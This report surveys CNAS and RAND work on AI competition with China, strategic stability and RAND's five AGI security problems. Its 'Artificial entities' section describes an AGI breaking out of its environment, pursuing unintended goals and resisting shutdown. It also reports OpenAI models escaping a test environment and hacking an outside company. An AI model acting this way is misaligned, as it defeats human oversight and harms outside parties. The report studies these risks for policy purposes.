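# CNAS and RAND on AI and AGI: competition, safety and stability

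## What are CNAS and RAND, and why does Washington listen to them on AI?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND are nonprofit research institutes that write for the people who run American foreign and defense policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who had both worked in the Pentagon under President Clinton, founded CNAS in Washington in 2007. RAND dates from the 1940s, has its headquarters in Santa Monica, California, and owes much of its fame to its Cold War work on nuclear deterrence. Since 2022 both institutes have expanded their work on artificial intelligence. Their researchers tend to worry both that China might overtake the United States in AI and that the technology might cause a catastrophe whoever leads. A government will usually want to develop AI faster if it acts on the first worry, and will sometimes want to slow down if it acts on the second, so the institutes'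 advice depends a good deal on how they weigh the two.

### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Authors disagree about where the threshold lies. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable", so two officials can agree that AGI is close but mean quite different machines.

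Compute is the computing power, mostly from advanced chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Governments are interested in it because chips are physical objects that few firms can make, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. With so few suppliers, governments can use export controls to limit foreigners' access to chips, chipmaking tools and related technology. The United States first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since.

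Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms out of fear. One way to lose it is through a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and both end up worse off. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in its own military networks so that it can repair them. The same model can find flaws in Chinese networks. Chinese officials cannot see what the Americans intend, so they assume the worst and rush a similar system into service with less testing. American officials now see a Chinese cyber weapon and cut their own testing to keep up. Neither government wanted to attack, but both are now more exposed to each other and to accidents with their own software.

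### RAND

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its name is a contraction of "research and development". RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025, after subcontracts, from more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. The Army, the Air Force, the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies together paid $184.9 million, or about 39 percent. (The Trump administration has called the Defense Department the Department of War since September 2025.) The Department of Homeland Security paid another $58.3 million. Private companies paid $2.9 million, less than one percent.

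RAND's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* report $555.7 million, using a wider measure that includes investment gains. They also show that federal agencies supplied 92 percent of RAND's revenue from American contracts and grants.

This money comes with access that most think tanks lack. RAND operates four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that do studies for the government and advise its leaders. The government trusts RAND with classified research. Clients largely choose the questions, so officials have a reason to read the studies they asked and paid for. RAND's researchers also testify before Congress, and most of their work is free to the public.

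People are another channel of influence, and one example is RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He worked for Oxford University and the World Bank before joining the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the American intelligence agencies, and later became its director, according to the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He then became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a think tank that also advises officials on AI. Under President Biden he held three White House posts on technology and national security, spanning the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He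 took over RAND on July 5, 2022, and RAND's *Leadership*, with entries from as late as July 2026, still lists him as president and chief executive.

Matheny came to RAND with both worries. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first summer there, lists his priorities as making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's term for the shrinking role of facts in American public life. In March 2023 he told the Senate homeland security committee that AI is difficult for the national security bureaucracy because commercial firms outside it drive the technology, which moves faster than government can change its policies. Even without a rival like China, a government would have trouble overseeing a technology that it does not build and has few experts to assess.

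RAND's AGI work sits in its Global and Emerging Risks division. According to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), the division includes the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, the Center for AI, Security, and Technology, a China Research Center, and a forecasting initiative. Chorev has directed the division since March 2026 and was previously second in command of the State Department's policy planning staff. His predecessor, Mitre, became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026 (RAND, 2026).

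RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. The best-known result is a 2025 paper by Mitre and Predd on five hard national security problems. They treat AGI as technically credible, though they do not claim to know that it is coming, and argue that dismissing it leaves the country at risk of being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". If AGI never comes, some analysts will have wasted their time, but the loss could be enormous if it arrives and the government has not thought about it. That is a good reason to study AGI, but it does not show how likely AGI is, or how much a government should spend or give up to prepare for it.

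### CNAS

CNAS has a small fraction of RAND's budget and no federal research centers. It influences policy through short reports, private workshops, press commentary and, above all, staff who come from government or go back to it. Both founders left for senior posts in the Obama administration in 2009. In December 2025, CNAS hired Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology and co-written the department's first technology diplomacy strategy (CNAS, 2025). In the same round, it hired James Sanders from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI capabilities and infrastructure.

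Paul Scharre, now executive vice president of CNAS, has shaped its AI work more than anyone else. In 2007 he was in Iraq with a US Army Ranger unit when it came upon a roadside bomb. He told TIME that he expected a technician in a heavy protective suit, but a small robot rolled up to defuse it. He later worked at the Pentagon, where he studied how robots could keep soldiers farther from danger and led the working group that drafted the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. He joined CNAS in 2013. His first book there, *Army of None* (2018), covers autonomous weapons, and his second, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), covers the wider AI competition between the United States and China.

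Scharre wants the United States to stay ahead in military AI, but he also expects accidents with weaponized AI, and he told TIME that some systems may be "simply too dangerous to build or deploy". He fears that without regulation at home or treaties abroad, countries could slide into a dangerous arms race. He says this is a minority view among national security professionals, most of whom put staying ahead of competitors first. He probably has standing with them partly because he wrote Pentagon policy before he began to criticize the field.

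In August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, CNAS (2022) started a multi-year project on AI safety and stability with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its three main tasks were to prevent catastrophic AI failures, to improve the Pentagon's procedures for checking that its AI is safe, and to study how governments might govern compute. In the announcement, CNAS described a security dilemma in which one nation's military moves affect others and can damage "mutual stability". It proposed confidence-building measures, such as notification, dialogue or conduct rules, that lower the risk of war by accident or misreading.

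CNAS has since renamed the project *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, replacing "safety" with "security", and its work on compute now aims to preserve American "advantage and leverage". The project's list of risks has also grown to include biological weapons, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system), none of which the 2022 announcement named. This suggests that the change is not a retreat from safety to suit a new administration. CNAS now also studies how Chinese leaders make decisions about AI and stability, which anyone who hopes to escape a security dilemma will need to understand.

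On November 10, 2026, CNAS opened an AI Policy Lab, which it called "a major expansion" of its AI work. The lab draws on the institute's technology, defense, regional and economic programs and is meant to bring together AI companies, researchers and security officials. CNAS's *AI Policy Lab* states that the United States and its allies must harness the benefits of AI, manage its risks and make sure that democracies lead. This statement of purpose does not explain what to do when those aims conflict.

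### Who pays, and does it matter?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds AI work at both institutes. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation. Many members of the movement regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The foundation funded the CNAS project in 2022 and still does. Because CNAS and RAND share this funder, their agreement that loss of control deserves officials' attention is weaker evidence than two wholly separate judgments would be.

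RAND has received large gifts, and Matheny personally decides how to spend them. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes a gift of $10.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave another $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund. Its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a $6 million gift to that center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists $2.5 million from May 2025. These four gifts total $24.5 million. RAND's donors also include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

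The money became a public controversy in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarized the Politico report, which said that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and that Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott, both "well-known effective altruists", had worked together in the Biden White House before moving to RAND. A later letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress, that RAND had "personal and financial connections" to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that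 those companies stood to benefit. As evidence, it cited Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but he had given up the seat in December 2023. Anthropic said he did so to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to conduct and share "research and analysis on critical topics of the day," according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). RAND also says that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it, and that it does not advocate for specific policies. This is a fairly strong defense of its work on the executive order, because Congress invites testimony in the hope that somebody will use it, and research institutes exist to give public advice that policymakers later adopt.

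The reply is weaker on another point, because donors can influence research by deciding which questions get studied, even if they never change a finding. RAND describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", and uses philanthropic money for subjects too new or too urgent to attract ordinary clients. AGI was such a subject in 2023. The Open Philanthropy gifts are small relative to RAND's whole income, but they must be much larger relative to its AI work, and they probably help explain why RAND took up AGI when it did. The gifts do not make the resulting analysis wrong, and critics would need to find errors in it to show that it is.

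CNAS faces a different mix of pressures. Its published donor list has for years included defense contractors, technology companies, and the American and allied governments. Its adjunct fellows, outside experts whose main jobs are elsewhere, include Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic. Anthropic has campaigned for tight controls on chip sales to China, and CNAS publishes recommendations on the same subject. CNAS typically responds that it keeps sole editorial control over its work and takes no institutional positions, so each report represents only its authors' views. It also prints Sellitto's employer next to his name. Such disclosures let readers take these interests into account, but readers still cannot tell what a fellow from an AI company might have said in a workshop.

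### The Pentagon pulls back

Government customers also have interests, and the Pentagon has shown that it can stop engaging with think tanks. In July 2025 it stopped officials from taking part in think tank events, days after it pulled out of the Aspen Security Forum, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025).

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo cancelling 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, starting in the 2026–27 academic year. CNAS, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations lost two fellowships each. RAND is not on the list, which is attached to the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026). *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* (Ma, 2026) covered the universities on the list, and the chief Pentagon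 spokesman confirmed the decision in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell* (Parnell, 2026).

The memo deals with officers' education and doesn't mention research contracts, meetings or advice, so it falls well short of a general break with CNAS. But a fellowship places an officer among a think tank's researchers for a year before the officer returns to the military, and CNAS has lost that connection. Experts who spoke to NOTUS expected the cuts to open a gap between the military and institutions that study subjects the military calls priorities, including AI.

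Hegseth's staff also drew up criteria for possible replacement hosts, including "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". That criterion applies only to the new fellowship partners. If the Pentagon extended it to research contracts, RAND would have far more to lose than CNAS.

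## What does CNAS's work say about winning the AI competition without causing a war?

In *Four Battlegrounds*, his 2023 book on the AI competition with China, Paul Scharre compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when nations rose or fell by how fast they industrialized and oil became worth fighting over. He argues that data, compute, talent and institutions will now play the part of coal, steel and oil. In a later interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he left out algorithms because they spread too quickly to give anyone a lasting edge, though that could change if the leading labs stopped sharing their methods.

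### The four battlegrounds

Scharre disagreed with analysts who thought China's larger population and close government surveillance gave it the lead in data. He argued that quality matters more than quantity, and that China restricts corporate data collection more tightly than the United States does, according to *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth, 2023). Data gathered by the police does not automatically reach commercial labs. American companies also have users worldwide, including more than two billion each on Facebook and YouTube. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that data is probably "a wash", though Chinese facial recognition firms do gain from state surveillance.

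Scharre thought the American advantage in compute was much clearer. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates contract chipmaking, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. American firms hold a large share of the market for other chipmaking equipment and dominate chip design software. Because TSMC relies on American technology, the US government can forbid it to make powerful chips for Chinese customers. Scharre wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips through export controls agreed with allies, and to bring more manufacturing back to the United States.

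China produces more top AI scientists than any other country, but many of them go to American universities and stay. The National Security Commission on AI called more high-skilled immigration a "national security imperative", and Scharre agreed that American visa policy was wasting an advantage. He wanted the United States to make entry easier for people with advanced degrees and to crack down on Chinese espionage and recruitment. But the crackdown may scare off the Chinese scientists whom the visas are meant to attract.

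Scharre saw no clear leader in institutions, which turn data, computing power and talent into something useful. One of his examples is JEDI, a cloud computing contract that the Pentagon proposed in 2017 and cancelled in 2021. According to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one camp could veto any award to Amazon and another could veto an award to any other company. Scharre wanted the Pentagon to make it much easier for start-ups to work with the military.

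### Has the compute advantage lasted?

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the American military is at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, so a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese labs "means nothing" to it. This somewhat weakens his case for denying China chips. The best reply is probably that adoption needs chips too. A country can copy a model cheaply, but it still needs a great deal of hardware to run that model across an army or an economy.

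The hardware gap is large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites gives only weak evidence about national totals, but Horinger is one of China's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

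Chinese labs have partly made up for this by using Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that is right, export controls had been restricting Chinese labs much less than they appeared to, and ending this access will slow those labs down.

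A rival can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees this as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The more distillation explains the narrowing, the less a lead in compute can protect a lead in models, since a rival can pick up some of what an American lab learned without paying for the original training.

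### Racing without an arms race

Scharre's second thesis is that competition can make both sides less safe, which he had already argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), two years before the book. That paper also disputes the term "arms race", which scholars usually reserve for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast. Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's threshold of more than 10 percent a year, against a normal 4 to 5 percent. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have added less than one percent to the total budget. The estimate is now old, but the Pentagon would have to spend vastly more on AI to reach Wallace's threshold.

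Scharre instead sees a security dilemma, which can do damage at any level of spending. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that states A and B have each built a drone swarm. Full testing takes a year, and rushed testing takes four months. The state that fields its swarm first gains 5 points, and the other loses 5. A state that rushes also loses an average of 3 points to accidents.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
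|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +2 |
| **A cuts testing** | A +2, B −5 | A −3, B −3 |

A does better by rushing whether B tests fully (2 rather than 0) or rushes (−3 rather than −5). B reasons the same way, so both rush, neither gets ahead, and both have unreliable drones.

The result depends on leaders valuing the lead more than they fear accidents. If they rated the harm from accidents at 6, each would test fully whatever the other did, without needing to trust its rival. So a government can do a lot by itself. This fits well with Scharre's advice to spend heavily on testing, tell other states why it matters, and stop talking about an "AI arms race", which makes second place sound fatal. But nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance, and Scharre warns that organizations under pressure may distort their own view of the risk.

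Scharre's best-documented case is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. This is good evidence that a military will skip tests to meet a deadline, but weaker evidence about rivalry, because the program manager blamed a funding deadline and not a foreign competitor. Scharre's examples with real competitors are commercial (self-driving cars and airline autopilots), and he says only that competition may have played a role in those accidents.

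Scharre argues that the Pentagon can rush important steps even when a program as a whole moves slowly. His example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from conception to first deployment but went into production before its first test flight.

Recent American policy has moved the wrong way by this standard. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into a range of military systems, he said, according to Lawfare, that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the terms of the example, he told everyone, including Chinese officers, that he cares more about keeping the lead than about avoiding accidents. He may be right about some systems, but a Chinese planner who believes him has a stronger reason to cut testing too.

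### How military AI could start an unwanted war

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, describes several ways military AI could lead to a war that nobody chose. One is rushed testing, but others could arise even if every system works as its makers intended.

Speed is the most familiar of these. If one side lets machines decide because they react faster, the other may have to follow, even if the machines decide badly. Scharre compares this to stock markets, where trading algorithms have caused "flash crashes". Exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading, but war has no regulator who could do the same. He does not expect machine-speed war soon on land or at sea. He told 80,000 Hours that it might be 30 or 40 years away on a large scale, but come much earlier in cyberspace.

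The more immediate danger is a crisis short of war, such as a standoff in the South China Sea. A human captain can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. That is no longer true of language models, which routinely handle vague instructions. Scharre has since taken a more careful position, accepting that a model might judge well but questioning how reliably it would do so in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

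Two further problems arise however intelligent the drone is. If it fires, the other side may not know whether a government ordered the attack, and may retaliate for an accident. If it has lost contact with its operators, they cannot recall it when their leaders agree to a cease-fire. Neither problem is new. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news traveled slowly.

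AI could also affect how well governments judge each other's strength. Officials cannot tell whose swarming software is better as easily as they can count tanks, and rivals who disagree about who would win are more likely to fight. But AI that sifts satellite images makes surprise attacks harder to hide. Horowitz and Scharre do not say which effect will be larger, and there is little evidence to settle the question.

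### Confidence-building measures

A CNAS paper lists confidence-building measures for discussion, without endorsing any of them. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to keep their navies from provoking each other. Such measures have had mixed results since then. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly border clashes in 2020, but both armies mostly avoided firearms, as they had promised, which probably saved lives.

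The broadest measures are statements of principle, codes of conduct, and talks between academics or between militaries. They are easy to adopt and commit governments to little, and they have made the most progress. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. CNAS (2024) reports that more than 40 other countries had endorsed the declaration by that November. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) puts the number at 60.

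A second group concerns testing. States could publish how they test military AI, agree on common standards, or share civilian research on AI safety. The drawback is that if the United States teaches China to test its weapons properly, Chinese weapons will have fewer accidents but will also work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre say that governments must weigh the danger of accidents against the danger of more effective enemy weapons. Helping looks worthwhile for drones that patrol near American ships in peacetime, since an accident could start a war. It looks worse for systems that are used only after a war has begun.

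CNAS's most promising idea is an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Most arms control for AI is very hard to verify because inspectors cannot easily check a drone's code, but anyone nearby can see whether a drone keeps its distance or fires first. States might agree that their drones will shoot only if someone shoots at them, and if every state follows that rule, no drone will start a fight. Scharre stresses that the agreement is for peacetime crises and that he would not expect it to hold in a war. Rules also fail when breaking them gives a military an advantage. Before World War I, the law required warships to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew, but submarines could not do this without surfacing and risking attack, so the rule collapsed.

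No such agreement exists. Horowitz was still proposing one in 2026, and suggested building on the existing US-China talks about maritime incidents. Those talks are a modest basis for one, since incidents continued after the two countries signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014. The 2021 list of measures also included visible markings to show how autonomous a vehicle is, and zones where autonomous systems may not go. No public agreement seems to cover either.

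### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

The last group of measures, on nuclear weapons, has produced the clearest promises. The United States pledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear use, and Britain and France have made similar statements. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Congress also called for a human in the loop in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. Russia is the main country missing from these commitments, and Scharre would like it to join.

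Nobody can verify promises not to automate nuclear launch, because the evidence would lie in software and secret procedures. Scharre thinks they are worth having anyway. The United States does not want to automate launch whatever other countries do, so it gives up nothing by promising not to. That holds only while governments do not want automation, and CNAS (2023) warned in a commentary that such commitments depend on time and circumstance.

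The promises also allow a president to make the final decision personally while relying on AI for the warning, the intelligence and the list of options. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw his computer report five incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted the computer more than Petrov did would still count as a human in the loop. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon has "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" on how to use AI in nuclear command, according to Futurism. A senior Trump administration official told Politico only that the administration supports human control.

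CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes and colleagues, gives a better guide to which uses are dangerous. It covers AI in nuclear command and warning systems, AI that changes the nuclear balance (for instance, by helping one side find the other's missiles), and conventional AI systems that could draw nuclear forces into a conflict. For each area, it considers what role people play, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether AI favors attack or defense. By these criteria, a program that checks missile warnings is fairly safe if it adds to the checks officers already have, but not if it replaces them all, even if a human makes the launch decision.

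Horowitz argues that a government's willingness to take the dangerous options depends on its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident in that ability has little reason to rely on unproven AI, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may want an automatic response despite the risk of error. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan will be most tempted, and he interprets Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear torpedoes and bombers as a response to its conventional weakness. He also expects the risk to be highest early on, when people trust a new technology too much. These claims are plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to test them.

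His argument complicates Scharre's first thesis, because if the United States wins the AI competition and gets much better at tracking mobile missiles, China may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Both men doubt that AI will make a disarming first strike practical, because mobile launchers move and submarines are hard to find. But Scharre points out that a defender may feel vulnerable anyway, and he thinks American drones and satellites are probably part of the reason China is building so many nuclear weapons. The same fear could push China to automate more. An American lead is therefore safer if Washington can convince Beijing that China's deterrent will survive, which requires talks. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticizes the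 Trump administration for failing since then to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

### What the reviewers objected to

Some military readers admired *Four Battlegrounds*. Bunker (2023), in *Book Review*, called it "fascinating and important" and recommended it to American officers and officials. Others objected to its framing, its treatment of AI risk and its portrayal of a contest between democracy and autocracy.

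The LessWrong *Book review* says "resources" would describe data, compute, talent and institutions better than "battlegrounds". The criticism is right about institutions, since the Pentagon would not buy software any faster if China's army bought it more slowly. But countries do fight over chips and scientists, because one country can deny chips to another or lure away its scientists. Scharre now tends to talk about "sources of national advantage", which is a better label.

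The same reviewer rightly found Scharre's book complacent about advanced AI, and Scharre now seems largely to agree. The book tells readers that they "needn't fear robots rising up", at least "not anytime soon", and it treats AI mostly as a tool of war. Scharre has since told 80,000 Hours that it is "kind of bonkers" to dismiss the idea that AGI could transform society within decades, and that things he had expected around 2040 are happening now. Biological weapons and self-adapting malware now scare him more than drone swarms do. CNAS has also since published reports on AGI itself.

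Scharre has conceded less about democracy. Siddarth accepts that the United States is well placed to win on Scharre's four battlegrounds, but complains that he never supplies the "positive agenda" for governing AI that he asks democracies to offer. She asks what they will do about a few companies controlling the best models, lost jobs, and citizens who have no say in any of it. Scharre later conceded that the United States had handled earlier job losses from globalization and automation poorly. He still thinks democracies will do better in the long run, because authoritarian governments get stuck with whatever their leader wants, as China did with its zero-Covid policy.

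The LessWrong reviewer goes further and accuses Scharre of steering the United States toward war with China, citing the roughly one quarter of the book that describes Chinese repression. This is unfair, because Scharre has spent years proposing agreements with Beijing. In the interview he also rejects a claim, popular in Washington, that China will automate its forces more readily because it distrusts its own people. He says the Chinese officers he talks to are wary of AI and want to keep control of it, but he worries that they will take risks if Xi orders them to hurry.

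Siddarth's sharper point is that Scharre avoids "arms race" but still calls the competition a "race", with leadership in AI and the power to set the coming century's rules as the prize. In 2021 Scharre had urged governments not to use language that tempts their rivals to cut corners. A Chinese official who reads his description of the race is unlikely to be reassured that he does not mean an arms race in the strict academic sense.

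## What are RAND's five hard national-security problems, and how well do they hold up?

Mitre and Predd published their five problems at RAND in February 2025. They thought it was risky to base a strategy on one forecast, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what form it will take. So they listed problems that any strategy would have to address, so that officials could check their plans against the list.

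A month later, Mitre presented the list to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if an AI lab announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The scenario is a good example because it does not depend on any definition of AGI. Even a model that could only write software would raise most of the problems on the list.

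### Wonder weapons and shifts in power

With a million such programmers, a government might find flaws in an enemy's networks much faster than the enemy could repair them. Mitre imagines a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind. He calls such a decisive capability a wonder weapon. It would bring a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain for whoever develops or deploys a technology first. Another candidate is a machine that accurately predicts how complicated events will turn out, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by the Pentagon research program SMA of a talk Mitre gave that June. He acknowledged that no such tools existed.

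AGI could also cause what Mitre calls a systemic shift, in which power moves more gradually as armies adopt the technology at scale. It might help forces that search for targets more than forces that hide, or make large numbers of cheap weapons more useful than a few precise ones. Mitre draws on Michael Horowitz's historical research to conclude that adopting a military technology matters more than inventing it first.

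That conclusion is somewhat at odds with the idea of wonder weapons. If adoption matters most, a lab breakthrough is of little use until an army has reorganized around it, and Scharre points out that the American military is slow to adopt AI. Cyber weapons may be an exception, since they need few new factories or troops.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that either problem justifies an all-out race. He makes his case in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume that RAND produced with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. He complains that people tend to assume AGI could do anything physics allows. On that assumption, no defense could work and nobody could trust even their own government with the technology, so there would be little left to discuss.

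Fearon prefers to ask what AGI would have to do to overcome nuclear deterrence. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To change that, an attacker would have to destroy all of those weapons at once or stop every one of them from arriving. Like Scharre and Horowitz, Fearon doubts that a disarming strike is practical, and he adds that nobody could rehearse an operation with thousands of steps. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city the way drugs are.

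This is persuasive about conquering nuclear powers, but Mitre made a narrower claim, that a wonder weapon could upset the military balance in "key theaters". The obvious one is Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided ability to cripple an enemy's command systems could greatly help conventional operations, at least for a while. So AGI might matter a great deal in the war Washington worries about most, even if it never makes invading China or the United States practical.

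Some of the countermeasures Fearon describes are themselves alarming, such as missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch and nuclear devices hidden in an adversary's country. He expects states to find ways to preserve deterrence, but he admits that the resulting arms race could be dangerous.

### Weapons of mass destruction for nonexperts

Mitre's third problem is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to untrained people how to make dangerous weapons. He notes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one. But AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could also help with some of the work.

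RAND has studied this problem more directly than the other four. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study in which 15 groups of three people played attackers planning a biological attack. All the groups had the internet, and some also had a language model. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. According to RAND, the models of that generation "did not measurably change the risk".

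The result was reassuring but not very strong. The study had so few groups that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, it tested planning rather than laboratory work, and the models it used are long out of date. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) argued that this study and a similar one should guide future research and not settle the question.

Two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey, reached a much more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They judged that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They called for better benchmarks, but warned that these alone might not be enough to avoid a catastrophe.

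The two RAND studies do not directly contradict each other, because they examined different questions and tested different models. A model may give good guidance without improving the plan of a team that can already search the internet. It may also describe a procedure well to someone who lacks the practical skill to carry it out. A review co-written by Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, found the field immature and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

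More recent work weakens that reassurance. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven AI agents on specialized biology software. The agents could take the first steps in using it, which may lower the expertise a user needs. The researchers recommended targeted tests of whether agents can also do design work.

No study here shows a nonexpert making a weapon with AI's help, and running that experiment ethically would be hard. But the evidence already justifies precautions. Fearon ranks this problem above wonder weapons because states can deter one another, while some individuals would use a deadly pathogen if they had one. He also thinks RAND's list should include propaganda that makes people distrust one another and their governments.

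### Artificial entities

The fourth problem is that an AI system might act independently in the world. Mitre describes an AGI with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its computer environment and pursues goals its designers did not intend. Such a system could have a reason to resist being shut down whatever its goal, because it could not achieve that goal once switched off.

This was the most speculative item on the list in early 2025, and Fearon said he had no considered view on it. It became less speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into an outside company. Escaping a test is far from acting as an independent power, but it was the first step in Mitre's scenario. Smarter models will not solve the problem by themselves because, as former OpenAI policy staffer Miles Brundage points out in the same volume,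 a system may understand what people want and still not act on it.

### Instability

Mitre's last problem is as much about fear as technology. If Chinese leaders believe that an American lab is months away from a wonder weapon, they may attack the lab or build up their forces, even if it is nowhere close. The RAND and Perry World House volume contains conflicting views on what makes this danger worse.

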